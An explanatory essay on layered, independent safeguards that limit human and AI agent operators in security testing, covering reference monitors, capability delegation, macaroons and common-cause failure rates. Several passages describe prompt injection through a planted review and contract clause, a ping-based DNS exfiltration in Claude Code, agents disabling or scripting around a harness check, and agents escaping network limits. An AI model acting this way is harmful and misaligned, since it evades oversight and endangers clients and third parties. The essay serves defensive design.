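# Control in depth: independent layered safeguards for human and AI operators in security work

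## What control in depth means and where it came from

Control in depth means placing several separately enforced safeguards on what a person or machine can do, so that no single failure lets either act without permission. It matters in security work because the job consists of acts that would be crimes without consent, such as breaking into a company's systems, copying its files and switching off its machines. People do this work, and increasingly so do AI agents, which are programs that use AI models to choose and carry out their own steps.

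Suppose a web shop hires a security firm to find its weaknesses. The shop signs a document that lists its own servers, permits attempts to break into them and sets the dates. The tester, a person or an AI agent, puts an item in the basket and goes to the checkout, which redirects every visitor to a payment supplier's server. The tester's tools follow the redirect automatically, as a browser would. The payment server runs old software with a well-known hole, and no technical barrier would stop the tester from exploiting it. But the tester has no authority to do so, because the shop does not own that server and had no power to permit an attack on it.

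The *operator* is the person or AI agent that carries out the work with tools and credentials. *Authority* is what someone entitled to give permission has allowed the operator to do, which can be much less than the operator is able to do. The *scope* is the client's written permission, which specifies the systems, actions and dates it covers. A *boundary* is any point where a person or program checks a requested action before it can go further. A *layer* is one safeguard with its own rule and its own means of enforcing it.

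A security firm could put several layers between the operator and the payment server. If the operator is an AI agent, the harness (the software that gives the model its tools and runs its actions) can check every address against the client's list before sending anything. A firewall on a separate machine can drop all traffic not bound for the shop. A colleague can review each break-in before it starts. Test accounts that work only on the shop would help less, because the hole in the payment server can be exploited without an account. An instruction to stay in scope hardly counts as a layer by this standard, because it works only if the operator obeys it.

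Each of these layers adds more protection when it is *independent* of the others, meaning that the failure of one does not make the failure of another more likely. Suppose the harness and the firewall load the same address list, and someone at the security firm has pasted the payment server's address into it by mistake. Both then let the attack through. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

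"Control in depth" has no standard definition. It draws on two established ideas that are easy to confuse, defence in depth and separation of privilege. Defence in depth, the older and broader of the two, is the practice of protecting a system with several layers, each meant to hold if another fails. Separation of privilege means requiring two or more separate conditions, such as two keys, before anyone gets access, so that a dangerous act needs more than one consent. A scheme for governing operators needs both ideas, which entered computer security by different routes.

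### Military doctrine and reactor safety

In its military sense, defence in depth means giving up ground to weaken an attack. The commander places troops and fortifications far behind the front line as well as on it, and lets the attacker advance through lightly held territory, expecting the attack to lose momentum as its supply lines stretch and its flanks are exposed. The defenders then counter-attack. At the Battle of Kursk in 1943, the Red Army drew the German offensive into a series of prepared lines that the Germans never fully penetrated, and the Soviet counter-offensive afterwards pushed the front hundreds of miles west.

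The doctrine transfers badly to security operators in one respect. A military defender can give up ground to gain time, but an operator's first attack on the payment server is already the unauthorized act. Delay helps only before that attack, and only if somebody is watching and uses the time.

Nuclear engineers kept the name "defence in depth" but changed what it covered. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), traces the idea to the practice of placing physical barriers between radioactive material and the environment. The barriers themselves needed protection, so designers added cautious margins, systems to control abnormal operation, and safety equipment for accidents. The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 drew more attention to human factors and to accidents in which several systems fail together, and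 the Chernobyl accident in 1986 drew more attention to regulation and the habits of organizations. *Assessment of Defence in Depth* (Yllera, 2017), a set of IAEA training slides, dates the first description of the now standard five levels to 1988.

Each level acts when the one before it has failed. Conservative design and good construction come first, to prevent abnormal operation. Monitoring and control systems then detect and correct any deviation. If that fails, engineered safety systems handle the kinds of accident the designers planned for. Accident management takes over when events go beyond those plans, and emergency response outside the plant limits the harm from any radioactive material that has escaped. The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) still uses the same five levels.

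Two of the IAEA advisory group's rules apply directly to operators. The first is that independence between levels is key, because the levels are meant to keep a failure at one from spreading to the next. The second, which is less well known and perhaps more useful, is that having several elements of defence does not justify running the plant with one of them missing. In the web shop example, the test stops when the firewall goes down, even though the harness is still checking addresses. This rule is easy to break because a system with a missing layer looks complete until something goes wrong.

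### Two people and a coded lock

Nuclear weapon safeguards are a closer ancestor of control in depth than reactor safeguards are. Reactor safeguards exist to prevent accidents, which no one is ever authorized to cause. Weapon designers want a weapon to detonate when authorized people order it, and at no other time. Even so, the best-known story about weapon safeguards is about an accident.

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) recounts an accident on 23 January 1961, when a B-52 bomber went into a spin over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and broke up, releasing two nuclear bombs. One of the bombs began its detonation process. It had four safety mechanisms, but the fall disengaged one and the break-up of the aircraft defeated two more, which left a single low-voltage switch. The paper draws the lesson that a handful of layers may be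 too few. The case also suggests that the number of layers can overstate the protection they give, because the same accident that released the bomb disabled three of its four safeguards.

To guard against a crew that decides to fire without orders, the armed forces used the two-person rule. Nobody may work alone with a weapon or launch one alone, and each person is there partly to watch the other. The rule fails if both people agree to do wrong. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting some of its weapons with permissive action links, coded locks that keep a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. If the crew doesn't have the code, agreeing to fire is not enough. The crew has the ability to fire, which consists of the weapon, the training and the opportunity, but the authority, represented by the code, has to come from elsewhere.

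The lock also blocks a lawful order if the code arrives late or never arrives. Every layer around an operator involves the same trade-off, because a check strict enough to stop all unauthorized actions will sometimes stop an authorized one.

### From the Ware report to the National Security Agency

The problem arose in computing when many people began to share one machine. In the late 1960s the US Department of Defense was buying time-sharing systems, which let users with different security clearances work at the same time from distant terminals. Locking the computer in a guarded room was no longer enough. A task force led by Willis Ware of the Rand Corporation studied what to do. Its 1970 report for the Defense Science Board, *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, is usually called the Ware report.

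The task force concluded that security needed a combination of hardware, software, communication, physical, personnel and administrative safeguards, and that "software safeguards alone are not sufficient". It acknowledged that operating systems were too large to test under every condition and that nobody could list all the ways they might fail. Nobody could therefore estimate the probability of a leak, which made redundancy sensible. The task force also wanted systems to be fail-safe, meaning that a system unable to determine whether a user should have access would withhold the information from that user while still serving the users it had verified. Security engineers now say that such a check *fails closed*. To keep running in a damaged state, a system needed a fallback set of safeguards, independent of the first. Even then, the task force warned, a protection and the check on that protection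 might fail at the same time.

The task force accepted that the government's vetting procedures worked, but still put a "severe obligation" on designers to limit the damage a disloyal insider could do. To see a secret, a person needed both a clearance, which recorded that investigators had found them trustworthy, and a need-to-know, which certified that their current task required that particular information. The web-shop client has in effect cleared the security firm by hiring it, but nobody has certified that the firm's task requires access to the payment server.

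The Defense Science Board task force also suggested that designers might build in emergency features to suspend controls or give designated individuals broad access. This is an early form of the *emergency override* (often called break-glass access), a recorded procedure that lets an authorized person bypass a check in an emergency.

Jerome Saltzer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was a member of the task force's technical panel. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), he and Schroeder set out eight design principles that security textbooks still teach. They too started by admitting that no one knew how to build a large system without flaws. The right-hand column below applies each principle to the web shop.

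| Principle | What it asks of a designer | In the web-shop test |
|---|---|---|
| Economy of mechanism | Keep the protective part small enough to inspect line by line | An address check that a reviewer can read in full |
| Fail-safe defaults | Refuse access unless something grants it | Any server missing from the client's list is off limits |
| Complete mediation | Check every access to every object | The check runs again after each redirect |
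| Open design | Depend on secret keys, never on a secret mechanism | The operator can read the rules and still cannot get past them |
| Separation of privilege | Where feasible, require two keys | A break-in needs both a valid scope and a colleague's approval |
| Least privilege | Give each user and program only what the job needs | Test accounts open the shop and nothing else |
| Least common mechanism | Share as little machinery between users as possible | Each client's test has its own machine and credentials |
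| Psychological acceptability | Make the protection easy to use correctly | The operator can see at once whether an address is in scope |

Defence in depth is not one of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles, though later writers sometimes credit them with it. The principle that bears on control in depth is separation of privilege, which they attribute to an observation R. Needham made in 1973. They argued that a mechanism that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs only one, and gave the bank safe-deposit box and the two-person firing of a nuclear weapon as examples. Once the mechanism is locked, its owner can separate the keys and make different programs, organizations or individuals responsible for them. From then on, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is ..." to compromise what it protects. This benefit depends on the keys being held separately, so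 it is lost when an AI agent can both request an approval and grant it.

Separation of privilege also protects less than people hope unless the other principles hold. The redirect in the web-shop case is a failure of complete mediation, because the tool checks the first address but not the one it redirects to. Requiring a second approval for the first address would not help. Saltzer and Schroeder offered the eight principles as warnings, not absolute rules. They had even more doubts about recording compromises instead of preventing them, since a clever attacker can undo both the logical damage and the stored records of tampering. An operator who controls the machine that keeps the logs can do the same.

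Twelve years later, David Clark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that soldiers worry most about secrets getting out, whereas companies worry about fraud and error. Companies have long had a remedy in *separation of duty*, which divides a transaction so that no one person can complete it alone. In the classic case, a clerk may prepare payment vouchers and, on other occasions, issue cheques, but may never issue a cheque for a voucher he prepared. To enforce this, a computer needs a record of who has handled each voucher as well as the clerk's job title, which Clark and Wilson considered a very difficult requirement. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* records a meeting held in Massachusetts in October 1987 in response to their paper. In security work, the same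 principle means that an operator who asks for a wider scope may not approve it, whatever the operator's seniority.

The US National Security Agency, the government's signals-intelligence service, established the name "defence in depth" in computer security by promoting it as a practical strategy for protecting networked systems. Ee and colleagues quote a Defense Department directive of October 2002 that defined it as the integration of people, technology and operations, with layers of protection within and among computer systems and products chosen according to their robustness. Some other bodies sort safeguards into physical, technical and administrative ones, while others arrange them in layers from the edge of the network inward to the data. Ee and colleagues defend this variety, arguing that computer systems and attackers change too fast for one scheme, which may be right for planning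 a company's security as a whole. But the 2002 definition does not mention independence, which the reactor engineers had treated as essential, and an organization could satisfy it with a dozen products that all accept the same administrator's password.

### Accidents, intruders and trusted operators

Part of the confusion comes from using one phrase for safeguards with different jobs. Some layers protect against accidents or hazards such as a cracked pipe or a falling bomb, while others protect against intruders, who look for gaps. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security*, a paper from a Canadian Nuclear Society conference, argues that the layers of fences, doors and alarms around a nuclear site are not independent in the way that reactor safety requires. Each only detects or delays an intruder, so they all depend on guards responding, and a longer delay is useless if none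 come.

The third problem, and the one control in depth addresses, is the trusted operator, who has a valid account, has passed the entry checks and is supposed to be inside. Every layer built to keep outsiders out will correctly let this operator through. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that the biggest complication in a shared computer system is that the "intruder" may be an otherwise legitimate user. The remaining safeguards are the layers that depend on what the operator is trying to do with the access, to which system and on whose behalf.

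Such layers need not imply suspicion of the operator. In one of Saltzer and Schroeder's examples, an airline lets its reservation agents make and cancel bookings but may not want them to print the full passenger list, so that a police request for the list goes to the proper level of management. The agent may be honest, but the decision belongs to management. In the web-shop case, the operator who causes the trouble is also most likely honest, since an automatic redirect is enough to cause it. A dishonest operator would look for a way around the address check, and an AI agent intent on finishing its task might do the same without malice. The layers around a trusted operator therefore have to stop both careless mistakes and deliberate attempts to get around them, and testing them against mistakes doesn't show that they will stop deliberate attempts.

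### The two halves of preserving authority

Preserving authority means that the operator can do only what the client has permitted, and that the people entitled to decide can still refuse, narrow or stop an action during the work. Most security engineering aims at the first of these.

A system can limit what the operator does and still give no one a way to intervene. Suppose a client has authorized two weeks of testing, and on the third day, in the middle of a sale, its shop starts to crash. The client wants to end the test, but the agent's credentials are good for another eleven days and nobody at the security firm answers the phone. Every action the agent takes is within scope, yet the client can't withdraw its permission. A good stop button without limits also fails, because the client can halt an attack on the payment supplier only after noticing it, when the harm is already done. Human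 testers need some power to stop the work too. A tester who sees an unfamiliar company's name on a login page should be free to stop and ask without the firm treating the pause as poor work.

Withdrawing permission while work is under way is difficult. Saltzer and Schroeder described the dilemma of an owner who withdraws access to a file while somebody is using it. Letting the user finish may be unacceptable if the owner has just realized that the file is sensitive, but cutting the user off at once may cause serious disruption. The problem is worse in a security test, because an agent halted halfway through a break-in may leave a disabled account or a planted program on the shop's server. Permission can also stay in effect after it is withdrawn. If a program stored its approval of an address this morning, somebody has to clear that approval when the client changes the scope at noon.

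They also ask a question that applies to every layer around an operator: "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?" Answering it requires checking whether O'Hara has permission, whether O'Hara can change the permission, whether O'Hara can change the rule about who may change it, and so on upward. If the operator can edit the client's list, excluding the payment server from it does not limit the operator, even if the harness checks every address against the list.

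## How authority passes a boundary without growing

A check limits an operator only if the operator cannot edit it, go around it or exploit a mistake in it. The US Air Force faced this problem in the early 1970s, when it wanted people with different clearances to program the same computers. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) presents the conclusions of an expert panel, which thought the Ware report's criteria were necessary but not sufficient. The panel started from the harsher assumption that the attacker is a legitimate user who can write and run any program.

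The panel proposed a *reference monitor*, a component that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson required the monitor to be tamper-proof, to handle every request, and to be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The address check in the web-shop tester's harness is a candidate for this job. If an AI agent has a command line on the machine that runs the harness, it can shut down the checking program, and every later request passes. If the agent can't touch the check but the check covers only its browser, the agent can write a short script that connects to the payment server directly, bypassing the check. Size causes a less obvious failure. If the check is a hundred thousand lines long, it may well treat some oddly written address as the shop's while the network software treats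 it as the payment supplier's. The check will then let an operator who finds that address attack the payment server.

Anderson's example was GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system's supervisor, most of which ran with that confinement switched off. Counting the supervisor as part of the monitor would have made the monitor far too large to analyse, because the supervisor and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions. Test teams had also broken into the supervisor. Even a good monitor depends on many other things, including correct identification of users, physical security, protected communications and working hardware. If someone steals a tester's password, the monitor will apply the tester's permissions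 to the thief.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, treats an AI model the way Anderson treated a user's program. The model may propose any action, and a monitor outside it determines which actions are carried out. The monitor blocks a forbidden action whether the proposal comes from an attacker's text, an error or some aim of the model's own.

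### Capabilities and the intersection rule

Anderson described permissions as a grid, with a row for each user or program, a column for each resource, and the permitted actions in the cells. A system can give each user the entries in their row. Such an entry is a *capability*, an unforgeable token that names a resource and permits stated uses of it. The holder can pass it on, so the system needs a rule about how much authority goes with it.

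The rule of *attenuation* is that authority may narrow when it passes to someone else, but never widen. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) expresses this with sets. If Cap(*s*) is everything that a component *s* may do, a parent may delegate to a child only when Cap(child) ⊆ Cap(parent). Applying the rule at each step of a chain gives Cap(*s*ₖ) ⊆ … ⊆ Cap(*s*₁), so the last component has no authority that the first lacked, however long the chain is.

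Security work has a chain of this kind. The client permits some things, the security firm permits its staff and agents some things, the day's task calls for some things, and the configuration of the operator's machine allows some things. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, defines effective authority as the intersection of all the sets in a chain, after the removal of expired permissions. For the web shop:

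*K*(effective) = *K*(client) ∩ *K*(firm) ∩ *K*(task) ∩ *K*(local)

In the table, "scan" means looking for open services, and "log in" means using a test account. The staging server is a copy of the shop for trying out changes.

| Host | Client | Security firm | Task | Local configuration | Allowed by all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | Scan, log in, break in | Scan, log in, break in | Scan, log in, break in | Scan, log in | Scan, log in |
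| Staging | Scan, log in, break in, restart | Scan, log in, break in | Scan, log in, break in, restart | Scan, log in, break in, restart | Scan, log in, break in |
| Mail | Scan | Scan | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Payment supplier | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Scan, log in, break in | Nothing |

Someone pasted the payment server into the local configuration by mistake, but this does no harm because the client never listed that server. The local configuration blocks break-ins on the live shop, and the firm's ban on restarts protects the staging server.

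The harness has to intersect pairs of host and action. If it intersected hosts and actions separately, it would wrongly allow a break-in on the live shop, because all four sources mention the shop and all four permit break-ins somewhere. Time limits also intersect, so if the client's permission lasts two weeks, the task ends on Friday and the machine's credentials last an hour, the operator has an hour. If the harness cannot read a list, it should treat that list as empty so that the check fails closed.

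Computing the intersection of the four lists is useful because people write them separately and make mistakes. If each list were a subset of the one before, the intersection would equal the last list. The calculation cannot help when all four lists are copies of one mistaken original.

Tallam's design goes further and rejects any request to widen a grant as malformed. No setting can express a grant wider than its parent, so an administrator cannot approve such a request by changing one. Someone who wants access to the payment server has to start a new chain with the payment supplier's own consent. In tests, Tallam's program computed the correct intersection for all 5,000 randomly generated chains and rejected all 5,000 attempts at widening. An average decision took about 5 to 15 microseconds. Tallam simulated the agents and the surrounding systems, so the tests show that the rule is easy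 to program and takes little compute, but they are not evidence about a working agent.

The rule also applies to only one action at a time. An agent with permission to read customer records on the staging server and to email a report outside the firm could use both permissions to leak the records. Tallam therefore has the monitor track what the agent has done during the session, so that reading confidential records can remove the permission to send anything out.

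### The confused deputy

A program can act within its own permissions and still do something that the person directing it had no right to do. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. The compiler recorded statistics in a file in its home directory, so the operating system let it write to any file there, including the company's billing records. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output, and one gave the name of the billing file. The compiler had permission to write to that file, though the customer did not, so it wrote the output there and the billing information was lost.

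Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, its own permission and the customer's, and no way to specify which it was using. Checking file names would not have worked, because the compiler's programmers could not know which files would later be sensitive, and a customer might have a legitimate reason to write to that directory. Tymshare added a command that let the compiler "switch hats" between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

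Capabilities remove the confusion. The customer gives the compiler a token for the output file instead of the file's name, and the token identifies the file and carries the customer's own permission to write to it. A customer without permission to write to the billing file has no token for it. The compiler keeps a separate token for its statistics file and never uses it for a customer's output.

An AI agent that reads untrusted text can be tricked in the same way. Suppose a product review on the web shop tells security testers to copy the customer database to a certain address. The reviewer has no authority, but the agent has credentials and may follow the instruction. This is *prompt injection*, and it works because a language model receives its instructions and the pages it visits as a single stream of text.

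Under Hardy's remedy, anything the agent does because of the review would carry the reviewer's authority, and the reviewer has none. Nobody yet knows how to do that precisely. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the only safe assumption at present is that a model's output derives from everything it has read. After the model reads a few web pages, every output carries the label of every source, and the labels no longer help anyone decide what to allow.

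Designers can still limit the deputy's authority. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that summarizes a confidential contract and passes the formatting to a second agent. A clause planted in the contract tells the reader to send its contents to an outside address. The second agent's grant specifies its holder, its purpose, the kinds of data it covers, the operations and destinations it allows, and how many times the holder may delegate it further. The outside address is not an allowed destination, so a monitor outside the model blocks the transfer.

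In one study, two openly available models each faced 45 attacks, which combined five office workflows, three ways of planting the malicious text and three kinds of violation. The models proposed what the attacker wanted in 42 and 44 cases, and a monitor outside the model blocked every attempt. This is good evidence for enforcing limits outside the model, because the models resisted almost none of the attacks. In a separate study of 90 longer conversations, the leakage rate fell from 0.844 to 0.20, and the agents still completed their tasks.

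Tallam claims that the intersection rule eliminates the confused deputy, because no deputy can exceed its caller's authority. This is true if the less privileged party is a link in the chain, as the Tymshare customer was. Someone who plants a review isn't a link, so the agent acts with the client's authority and every check passes. The damage stays within the scope, but in a security test the scope may include breaking into the client's servers. In a related result, Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that a monitor which ignores the content and quantity of data cannot prevent a leak to a destination the agent may use and the attacker can observe.

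### Grants that a holder can only narrow

Authority often passes between people and programs that share no database, so each grant has to include its own limits. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a credential that lets any holder add restrictions, called caveats, but lets no holder remove them. The credential relies on an HMAC, a short code that a computer calculates from a message and a secret key. Nobody can produce the right code without the key, or work out the key from the code.

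Suppose all of the tester's traffic leaves through a gateway on a separate machine, which demands a macaroon with each request. The gateway alone knows the root key *K*. It issues a macaroon with a random identifier, the firm restricts it to the staging server, and the team leader adds an expiry time:

```
signature 0 = HMAC(K, identifier)
signature 1 = HMAC(signature 0, "host is staging")
signature 2 = HMAC(signature 1, "expires at 18:00")
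```

The agent receives the identifier, the two caveats and signature 2. It can add a third caveat for a helper agent by using signature 2 as the next key, without contacting the gateway. It would need signature 1 to remove the expiry time, but it never received that signature and cannot calculate it. The gateway starts from *K*, recomputes the sequence and compares the result with the signature it was given, then checks that the request satisfies every caveat. If a macaroon has several expiry times, the earliest applies, as Madden (2024) notes in slides on the design.

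A caveat can also require evidence from someone else. The firm might, for example, require a colleague's fresh approval for each break-in, which builds separation of privilege into the credential. But a caveat restricts only the copy that carries it. If the firm leaves its own, wider macaroon on the agent's machine, the agent can use that one instead.

A credential usually protects the service that checks it, but the payment server never requires one from the tester, so the gateway has to check the operator's outgoing requests. If it used macaroons, the client would have to trust the firm not to widen its own scope, because whoever verifies a macaroon holds the root key and can also issue new ones. With digital signatures, the client could instead sign the scope with a private key and give the gateway a public key that can check grants but not create them. *AgentCap* (2026) uses signatures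 this way at each step of a delegation between AI agents, and Birgisson and colleagues outline a public-key version of macaroons. Macaroons also have no standard, which Madden's slides give as a reason for caution.

Birgisson and colleagues list four ways to withdraw a credential already in circulation. The issuer can make it expire within seconds or minutes, require recent proof that it is still valid, have it checked against an external list of revoked credentials, or split the authority so that the holder must gather fresh pieces before each use. Short lifetimes are simple, but the agent keeps its authority until the credential expires. A revocation list takes effect at once, provided the gateway can reach it and refuses requests when it can't.

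Delegation makes authority harder to withdraw. Tallam's chain records what each party held when it delegated, so a grant made before the client reduces the scope keeps its old limits until somebody narrows or revokes it. In *DelegateGuard*, revoking one grant revokes every grant derived from it, so revoking the main task's grant when the task ends also removes the authority of any helper agent that resumes later. *AgentCap* checks every link for revocation each time instead of relying on a stored result. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) separates the limit of an agent's delegated authority from what it can currently exercise, so a client could suspend a test while investigating a crash without having to negotiate a new scope afterwards.

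Replay is the unauthorized reuse of a valid credential or request. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists credential theft and replay among its main threats. Caveats can tie a macaroon to one network address or to one device's encrypted connection, so a thief elsewhere cannot use it. These caveats do not stop the original device from sending the same request twice. If the client approved a break-in only once, the gateway also needs to record a one-time number and reject any reuse of it.

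The recent designs share the principle that a system should preserve the whole delegation chain and narrow the scope each time authority passes on. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that this principle is an intuition shared by a small number of early sources, not a settled consensus. The designs differ mostly in how they check that a grant has become narrower. *InterSAGE* (2026), for example, reduces the check to intersecting sets and verifying signatures, with no policy language to interpret at each step. The mathematics of narrowing is sound enough, but there is much less evidence about how these systems behave in daily use.

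### How people keep their authority

An operator needs no credential to refuse an action, because a grant permits the action without obliging anyone to carry it out. A tester can decline a break-in that looks wrong even if all four lists allow it. But the refusal has little effect if the harness then offers the same step to other agents until one accepts, so the harness should hold the step until a named person has decided.

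Besides allowing or blocking an action, Tallam's monitor can pause the agent, escalate the decision to a person, let the action proceed with narrower permissions, modify the action, defer it until some condition holds, or roll back what the agent has already done. Tallam ties escalation to the permission rather than to a particular command. An agent could get around a rule such as "ask before running the exploit program" by using a script to achieve the same break-in. A rule that covers anything requiring break-in permission applies to both the program and the script. People who receive too many approval requests may start approving them without looking, a problem that Tallam does not solve.

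A stop command should go to the gateway as well as to the agent. A message asking the agent to stop works only if the agent reads and obeys it, whereas revoking the first grant in the chain makes every later request fail. According to Tallam, blocking a command is enough only until it leaves the system. After that, the system has to reverse the command's effects, and some, such as a sent email, cannot be reversed. In case a halted agent leaves anything behind on the shop's server, the client can sign a clean-up grant in advance that permits only the removal of the tester's own files and accounts.

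Stopping a test should be easier than widening its scope. A mistaken stop wastes some hours of testing, while a mistaken extension of scope can lead to a crime against a third party. It makes sense to let the client's duty engineer, the tester or the firm's manager stop the test alone, but none of them should be able to extend the scope alone.

In an emergency, people may need more authority than usual. Suppose a break-in attempt has frozen the staging server an hour before the shop needs it for a rehearsal. The client and the task both allow a restart, but the firm forbids it. An emergency override lets a named manager suspend the firm's own rule for that server and that action for ten minutes. The manager cannot use an override to touch the payment server, however urgent the reason, because the firm never had authority over it and an override can't replace the owner's consent.

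The gateway should notify the client when anyone uses the override, and somebody other than the user should review it afterwards. The reviewer needs a record that the user could not alter. One method is to put a digest of the previous entry in each log entry, so that a deletion breaks the sequence. In Tallam's 2,000 trials, each deleting one random entry, this method detected 88.2 percent of the deletions. It missed those at the end of the log, where no later entry refers to the missing one. Adding a regular signed statement of the latest digest raised detection to 100 percent. The end of the log matters most for overrides, since a manager who has just misused one has a motive to delete the newest entry. If reviews repeatedly find the same override, the ordinary rule is probably too strict.

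### A few small gates or many weak layers

Anderson's requirement that the monitor be small poses a problem for control in depth. If one small monitor handles every request and its designers have proved that it works, ten more filters may add only delay, false alarms and more software to attack. Weak layers also tend to rest on weak evidence. Anderson pointed out that when a test team fails to break into a system, the system's security remains unknown.

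*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds to the case against layers made of language models. A guard model cannot be proved correct because it has no exact specification, and attackers can craft inputs that defeat both a model and its guard. People can, however, read and analyse the rules of a small gate. As long as the gate works correctly, removing a permission cannot undo an earlier prohibition, so each added restriction is a definite gain.

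An approval check can work correctly and still enforce the wrong policy. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but its developers let it run `ping` without approval. `ping` checks whether a machine is reachable, first looking up the machine's name through a name server. Instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent put a secret key into the name, and the lookup would then send the key to a server the attacker controlled. The mistake was in the list of permitted commands, so proving that the software applied the list correctly would not have helped.

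The position paper accepts this point. Turning a client's instructions into a formal policy that can be shown to mean the same thing is still an unsolved problem. Tran-Truong and colleagues likewise say that their monitor does not "repair an overbroad policy". In security work, someone has to translate a scope document into addresses and commands, and a verified gate will not catch an error made at that stage.

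Tallam's architecture increases the risk by having one component judge each action, while the controls on the network, identities, machines and data enforce its decisions. The argument for this is reasonable, since four controls that each have partial information may all approve an action that the full chain forbids. But the firewall then applies no rule of its own. Tallam concedes that a compromise of the deciding component "would be catastrophic", and an error in its policy would also affect all four controls.

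Sceptics add that a capable enough agent will find a way around any gate. In response, the position paper cites a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their network restrictions through a shared service for downloading software packages. That service could make outside requests on the agents' behalf, so the system failed Anderson's requirement that every request go through the monitor. This explanation is convincing, but it weakens the case for relying on small gates alone, because designers must also verify any service that will forward a request, and a general-purpose package service is not small.

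A small, verified gate on a separate machine should control every route out, because nothing else enforces a limit as reliably. The most useful layers to add are those that can catch errors in the gate's policy, such as a colleague who compares the address list with the signed scope, or a check of who owns each server before its address is added.

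## What independence between layers is worth

An extra safeguard is worth having to the extent that it stops actions the other safeguards let through. Suppose four layers stand between the tester and the payment server: the address check in the harness, the firewall on a separate machine, a program that looks up who owns each server, and a colleague's review. Each misses one out-of-scope request in ten. If they fail independently, the chance that all four miss the same request is

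0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000. This *product rule* is the main argument for layering, because four mediocre checks are usually easier to build than one check that fails only once in 10,000 requests.

Multiplying two layers' overall miss rates gives the chance that both miss a request only if their misses are independent. In general, that chance is the first layer's miss rate multiplied by the second layer's miss rate on requests that get past the first. If the harness and the firewall each miss 10 percent of all out-of-scope requests, but the firewall misses 60 percent of those that get past the harness, the two together miss 6 percent instead of 1 percent. Testing the firewall on its own would measure the 10 percent rate but not the 60 percent rate.

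In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) apply the product rule to an AI assistant that answers an insurance officer's questions. In their example, the model refuses 60 percent of malicious instructions typed by a user, an input filter catches 70 percent and an output filter catches 50 percent, so 6 percent get through (0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5). The same three layers let through 42 percent of malicious instructions hidden in documents, because the documents the assistant retrieves do not pass through the input filter. The layers stop none of the requests for documents that the officer has no right to read, but an access check on each document lets only 2 percent of those requests through.

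Darapaneni and colleagues chose these rates for illustration rather than measuring them, so the percentages don't show how real products perform. Even so, a layer that cannot detect a kind of attack multiplies the risk from that attack by one, so it does not count as a layer against it.

### Failures with a shared cause

Common-cause failures affect AI filters too, and Darapaneni and colleagues give two examples. Filters built on the same family of models tend to fail on the same input. Also, if the input filter cannot parse Telugu written in Latin letters, the output filter probably can't either.

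Nuclear engineers did much of the early work on estimating common-cause failures. Rausand and Lundteigen write in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that the first guideline on modelling them was the US *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975. The simplest model has one parameter, β (beta), which ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* defines as the share of a component's failure rate that comes from common causes. The remaining share, 1 − β, comes from failures of that component alone.

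Take the four layers again, each with a miss rate *Q* of 0.1, and suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures are shared. The shared part is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and each layer's separate part is 0.09. All four layers fail if the shared cause occurs or if all four separate failures coincide:

P(all fail) ≈ β*Q* + ((1 − β)*Q*)⁴ = 0.01 + 0.09⁴ ≈ 0.01007

That is about one request in 100, a hundred times worse than the product rule predicts. The table shows that the later layers add little.

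| Layers | If independent, all miss | If a tenth of failures are shared, all miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 55 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 93 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 99 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |

Adding layers cannot bring the joint rate below β*Q*, but halving β nearly halves the joint rate of the four existing layers, to about one in 200. A firm that already has two or three layers will therefore usually gain more by finding what those layers share than by buying another.

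The model is crude because it assumes that a common cause disables every component at once, as PTC's *Beta Factor Model* points out. In practice, a bad address list might make the harness and the firewall fail without misleading the colleague. Industrial engineers often use values of β between 1 and 10 percent for hardware, but the layers around a security operator have no established value. The model is most useful for showing how much a small proportion of shared failures changes the answer.

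### Wrongful denials and absent approvers

Layers also stop work that the client has authorized. If each of four layers wrongly denies 2 percent of legitimate actions, and the denials are independent, the operator loses

1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 7.8 percent

of them. In a test with 500 legitimate actions, that is about 39 interruptions. In the insurance example, the input and output filters alone block 4.9 percent of legitimate requests.

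Independence between layers reduces wrongful permissions but increases wrongful denials. If all four layers wrongly deny the same unusual requests, the operator loses only 2 percent of its legitimate requests, compared with 7.8 percent if the layers err independently. A firm therefore has to check both rates before adding a layer. A fifth layer like the other four would raise wrongful denials from 7.8 to 9.6 percent. If a tenth of failures are shared, it would lower the joint miss rate by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

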